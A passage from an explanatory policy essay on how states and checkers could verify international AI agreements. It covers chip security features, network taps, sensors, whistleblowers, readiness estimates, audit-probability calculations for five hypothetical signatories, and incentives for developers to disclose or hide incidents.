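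Foreign governments have more reason for doubt. American officials might thoroughly test whether a model could help criminals attack American networks, but never test whether American agencies could use it against another country. The American government would have the same problem with a secret Chinese test.

Governments could make the tests more informative without publishing the questions. For each model, they could name the version, the test date, the types of risk covered and the organisation that ran the tests, and say whether the developer had to change anything. Under a shared standard, a checker could then record that a government had tested the model by a method the checker hadn't seen, but shouldn't record that the model had passed an independent evaluation.

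### Six ways for states to check each other

A government would need more than the word of evaluators invited by its rival. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six largely independent "layers" of checks. It adapts the IAEA's framework, so a checker must confirm both that a signatory's declared computing followed the rules and that the signatory hasn't hidden any other large-scale computing. The proposal covers projects that use thousands of advanced AI chips for several months.

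| Layer | What it observes | How it protects secrets | What exists now | What must be built |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The code, data and models that chips run | The chip releases only an agreed result | Early versions on leading chips | Features that can withstand a hostile state |
| Network taps | Samples of the data passing between chips | Both sides vet the device and limit what leaves it | Mature networking technology | Suitable taps, and software to interpret the samples |
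| Physical sensors | Power use, heat and similar signals | Trusted computers analyse the readings, and repeat some declared work, in a secure place | Ordinary sensors | Reliable ways to match readings to declared work |
| Whistleblower programmes | Violations that staff know about | Staff report privately, on a narrow range of subjects | Methods that are ready to use | Legal protection and regular contact with the checker |
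| Staff interviews | Whether employees' accounts agree | Both sides fix the subjects in advance | Long experience from other fields | Agreed questions and access to staff |
| National intelligence | Whatever agencies can collect | The monitored state has no say | Existing agencies | Ways to share findings that other states will believe |

The first layer relies on "confidential computing", in which a chip runs a program on data that stays hidden from the people involved. A developer and an evaluator would both inspect the program, then the developer would supply its encrypted model and the evaluator its encrypted test. The chip would run the program and return a signed result without revealing the model to the evaluator or the test questions to the developer. Hiding the questions is useful when they contain dangerous knowledge about biological weapons.

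Harack describes a demonstration of this approach by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy technology. He thinks the approach could already work at scale for commercial models. But he warns against trusting current chips with state secrets, because their designers didn't build them to resist a determined attack by a great power.

For more sensitive work, *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes a neutral data centre that both sides would build and guard. While a state trains a model, its equipment would produce short codes that identify the data without revealing it. The state would later bring the data to the neutral centre, where a computer would confirm that the data matched the codes and then run the agreed tests. Only the results would leave the building. This resembles the information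 barriers for nuclear warheads, which also require both sides to trust the equipment.

The three layers that rely on people need much less equipment. Baker and colleagues note that OpenAI credited 287 of its own contributors to GPT-4 and Google credited 1,254 to Gemini, so a large violation would be hard to hide from everyone involved. They also expect this advantage to shrink as AI takes over more of the engineering. A government can also screen and watch its staff more closely than a company can, so staff silence is less reassuring in a classified programme than in a commercial lab.

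No single layer of checks would have to verify the whole agreement on its own. For example, a whistleblower could reveal that someone had tampered with a sensor. But, as with nuclear material, extra checks at declared sites would give little assurance about hidden ones.

### How soon the checks could be ready

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, look at three narrower tasks: finding AI chips, confirming that known chips aren't carrying out a prohibited training run, and checking that a model evaluation is genuine. Inspectors could start the first task now by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras. Most of the other methods need years of research.

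The published estimates vary with the method:

| Method | When it could be ready | Who estimates this |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections that count chips | Immediately, with access | Scher and Thiergart |
| Confidential tests of commercial models | Now | Harack |
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | At short notice | Baker and colleagues |
| Monitoring devices outside the chips | Perhaps several months of focused effort | Harack and colleagues |
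| One type of secure processor attached to existing chips | Less than two years to design and test | Scher and Thiergart |
| New security features inside chips | Several years | Harack and colleagues |
| Verified rules for computing in data centres | Within five years of serious effort | Harack and colleagues |

The estimate of several months looks optimistic for anything beyond a first version. Baker and colleagues calculate that precise monitoring might need a device for every AI chip in a data centre, which would mean making and installing millions. Fewer devices could provide less precise monitoring. Harack and colleagues say that the cost and difficulty of using their network equipment at scale are largely unknown. Replacing insecure chips would be slower and more expensive. At $30,000 each, four million chips would cost $120 billion.

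All these estimates assume a serious effort, and little work had begun when the researchers wrote. Baker and colleagues list $4.1 million in grants for one family of devices in 2024, and an expected $2 million to $10 million for related hardware in 2025. In April 2026 Harack was still urging governments and companies to start. A 2025 estimate of "five years" is therefore not a forecast for 2030.

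Even working equipment could prove only that a state had run the agreed test on the right model, not that the test measured the danger. Scher and Thiergart warn that many important properties of AI systems may remain impossible to verify because the science of evaluation is young. Some uses of AI may also be impossible to verify for political reasons. Harack and colleagues expect only limited verification of rules for AI-enabled weapons even after five years of work.

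The equipment could also do harm, for example by leaking secrets or concentrating power. Some proposed chips would block work that broke the rules, so whoever controlled the permissions could switch off another country's data centres. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action. A state that feared a shutdown might reasonably accept monitoring but reject this kind of chip.

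The threshold of thousands of chips for several months would also miss some capable models. DeepSeek-V3's training, for example, would have taken only about seven weeks on 2,000 H100 chips. If a standard includes small developers, checking their compliance therefore requires evaluating their models directly rather than relying on monitoring large data centres.

### Five signatories under one rule

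Consider a standard with two duties. An outsider must evaluate every model before its release, and the signatory must report any serious incident within 15 days. For a secret government model, "release" means its first operational use. The two duties are the same for everyone, but the proof varies:

| Signatory | Evidence | Substitute evidence | Permitted finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open leading lab | Full evaluation reports, incident logs and staff interviews | Redacted passages that the checker reads in confidence | Complied, for the models checked |
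| Private company with few safety staff | Short evaluation reports and incident forms | A shared test that an outside evaluator runs for the company | Complied if the records are complete, otherwise incomplete with help offered |
| Small open-weight developer | A dated evaluation from before the weights went online | Outsiders' tests of the released weights | Complied on evaluation, but only known incidents covered |
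| Classified government programme | Reports by an evaluator with security clearance, and a sealed incident log | A yes-or-no result from equipment that both sides trust | Declared models evaluated, with no conclusion about others |
| State with no AI institute | A list of models and a named office for incidents | Tests by another country's institute or a regional body | Complied if the borrowed tests cover every model, otherwise no conclusion |

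The private company should get help before anyone treats its missing records as suspicious. An outside evaluator could run the tests, but the company would still need someone who can recognise and report incidents.

Anyone can download the open-weight developer's model and repeat the evaluation, so its evaluation results are unusually good evidence. The date of the evaluation still matters, because the developer can't recall the weights if a test after release finds a danger. The developer also can't see what people do with their copies. The checker could partly make up for this by providing a public channel for users and victims to report incidents.

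The government programme is the hardest to check, because an evaluator with clearance may work for the same government and current confidential computing isn't secure enough for the most sensitive secrets. A neutral data centre might one day support a stronger finding. Until then, the checker should state who evaluated the programme and what nobody outside the government could confirm. It shouldn't give the programme the same finding as the open lab just because both submitted the required forms.

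The state with no institute could receive a better finding than the government programme. If it has two models and a neighbour's institute evaluates both, it can comply fully without building its own. In years when it has no models, it should still submit its list and state that there are none.

Suppose these five signatories have 70 models between them, and each signatory has hidden one breach, such as a missing evaluation or an unreported incident. The checker picks models to audit at random, and auditing a model with a hidden breach always reveals it.

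| Signatory | Models | Similar number of audits | Chance of finding the breach | Audits for at least an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open leading lab | 40 | 4 | 10% | 32 |
| Private company | 12 | 4 | 33% | 10 |
| Small open-weight developer | 6 | 4 | 67% | 5 |
| Classified government programme | 10 | 4 | 40% | 8 |
| State with no AI institute | 2 | 2 | 100% | 2 |
| Total | 70 | 18 | | 57 |

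Giving each signatory four audits, or two if it has only two models, provides very uneven assurance despite appearing fair. Achieving an 80 per cent chance of detection for every signatory takes more than three times as many audits, with over half of them at the open lab.

The checker couldn't make all 57 audits as thorough as Apollo's work at OpenAI, which took six people four months, or two person-years. At that rate, 57 of them would take 114 person-years, so the audits would have to be much lighter. An auditor could confirm the date of the outside evaluation, compare the incident log with technical records and interview a few employees, without repeating the evaluation itself.

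Like the earlier calculation for nuclear material, this one assumes that the checker recognises every breach and that signatories declare everything they have. If the government programme has 12 models but declares 10, and a breach is equally likely to be in any of the 12, eight audits would have only a 67 per cent chance of finding it.

### The penalty for openness

Open developers can object that a system like this punishes them for disclosing more. Anthropic gave METR access, and METR then reported on how much Anthropic was using AI to speed up the development of new models. NPR describes the concern that followed, and some people called for new regulation. A company that used AI this way in secret would have avoided that report. METR had a similar problem when Gyges used METR's disclosure of its social ties as evidence against its independence.

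The objection doesn't make the criticism wrong. People should be able to act on what an assessor finds, and disclosing dangerous conduct doesn't excuse it. Openness also has rewards. Even Mowshowitz, who criticises OpenAI for falling short of Altman's pledge, welcomes its voluntary decision to let in credible assessors. Nobody has measured whether the rewards outweigh the drawbacks, and the answer probably differs between companies.

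The incentive to hide incidents is still a problem when checks are limited. Suppose a company loses 1 unit of reputation if it reports an incident and 3 if an auditor exposes one it hid. A company that cares only about its reputation will report if its chance of exposure is above one in three. With four audits, the lab with 40 models has a 10 per cent chance of exposure, so it would lose only 0.3 units on average by hiding the incident. If the chance were 80 per cent, it would lose 2.4 units on average by hiding the incident, so it would lose less by reporting it. Closer checks on everyone therefore protect the developers that would have been honest anyway.

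Better reporting would help too, because a simple count of published incidents favours companies that disclose few. Each signatory could report on a common form how much it used its models, how it looked for incidents and how many it found. If a signatory doesn't answer a question, the checker should publish "not disclosed" rather than zero. The checker could also grade conduct and disclosure separately, which the AI Safety Index doesn't do.

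Regulators could impose lower penalties for incidents that a signatory reports itself. In American aviation, for example, a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation to a confidential scheme run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. An AI version would need similar limits, and it shouldn't prevent victims from suing. It also shouldn't keep serious incidents confidential, because other developers may need to fix the same fault.

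The checker can also reward openness with fewer audits. Suppose the open lab publishes enough evidence for outsiders to rule out a breach in 24 of its 40 models. The checker then needs to audit only 13 of the remaining 16, instead of 32 of the 40, to have an 80 per cent chance of finding a breach. This cuts the total for all five signatories from 57 audits to 38. The checker should still audit a few of the 24 at random, because the lab chose what to publish.
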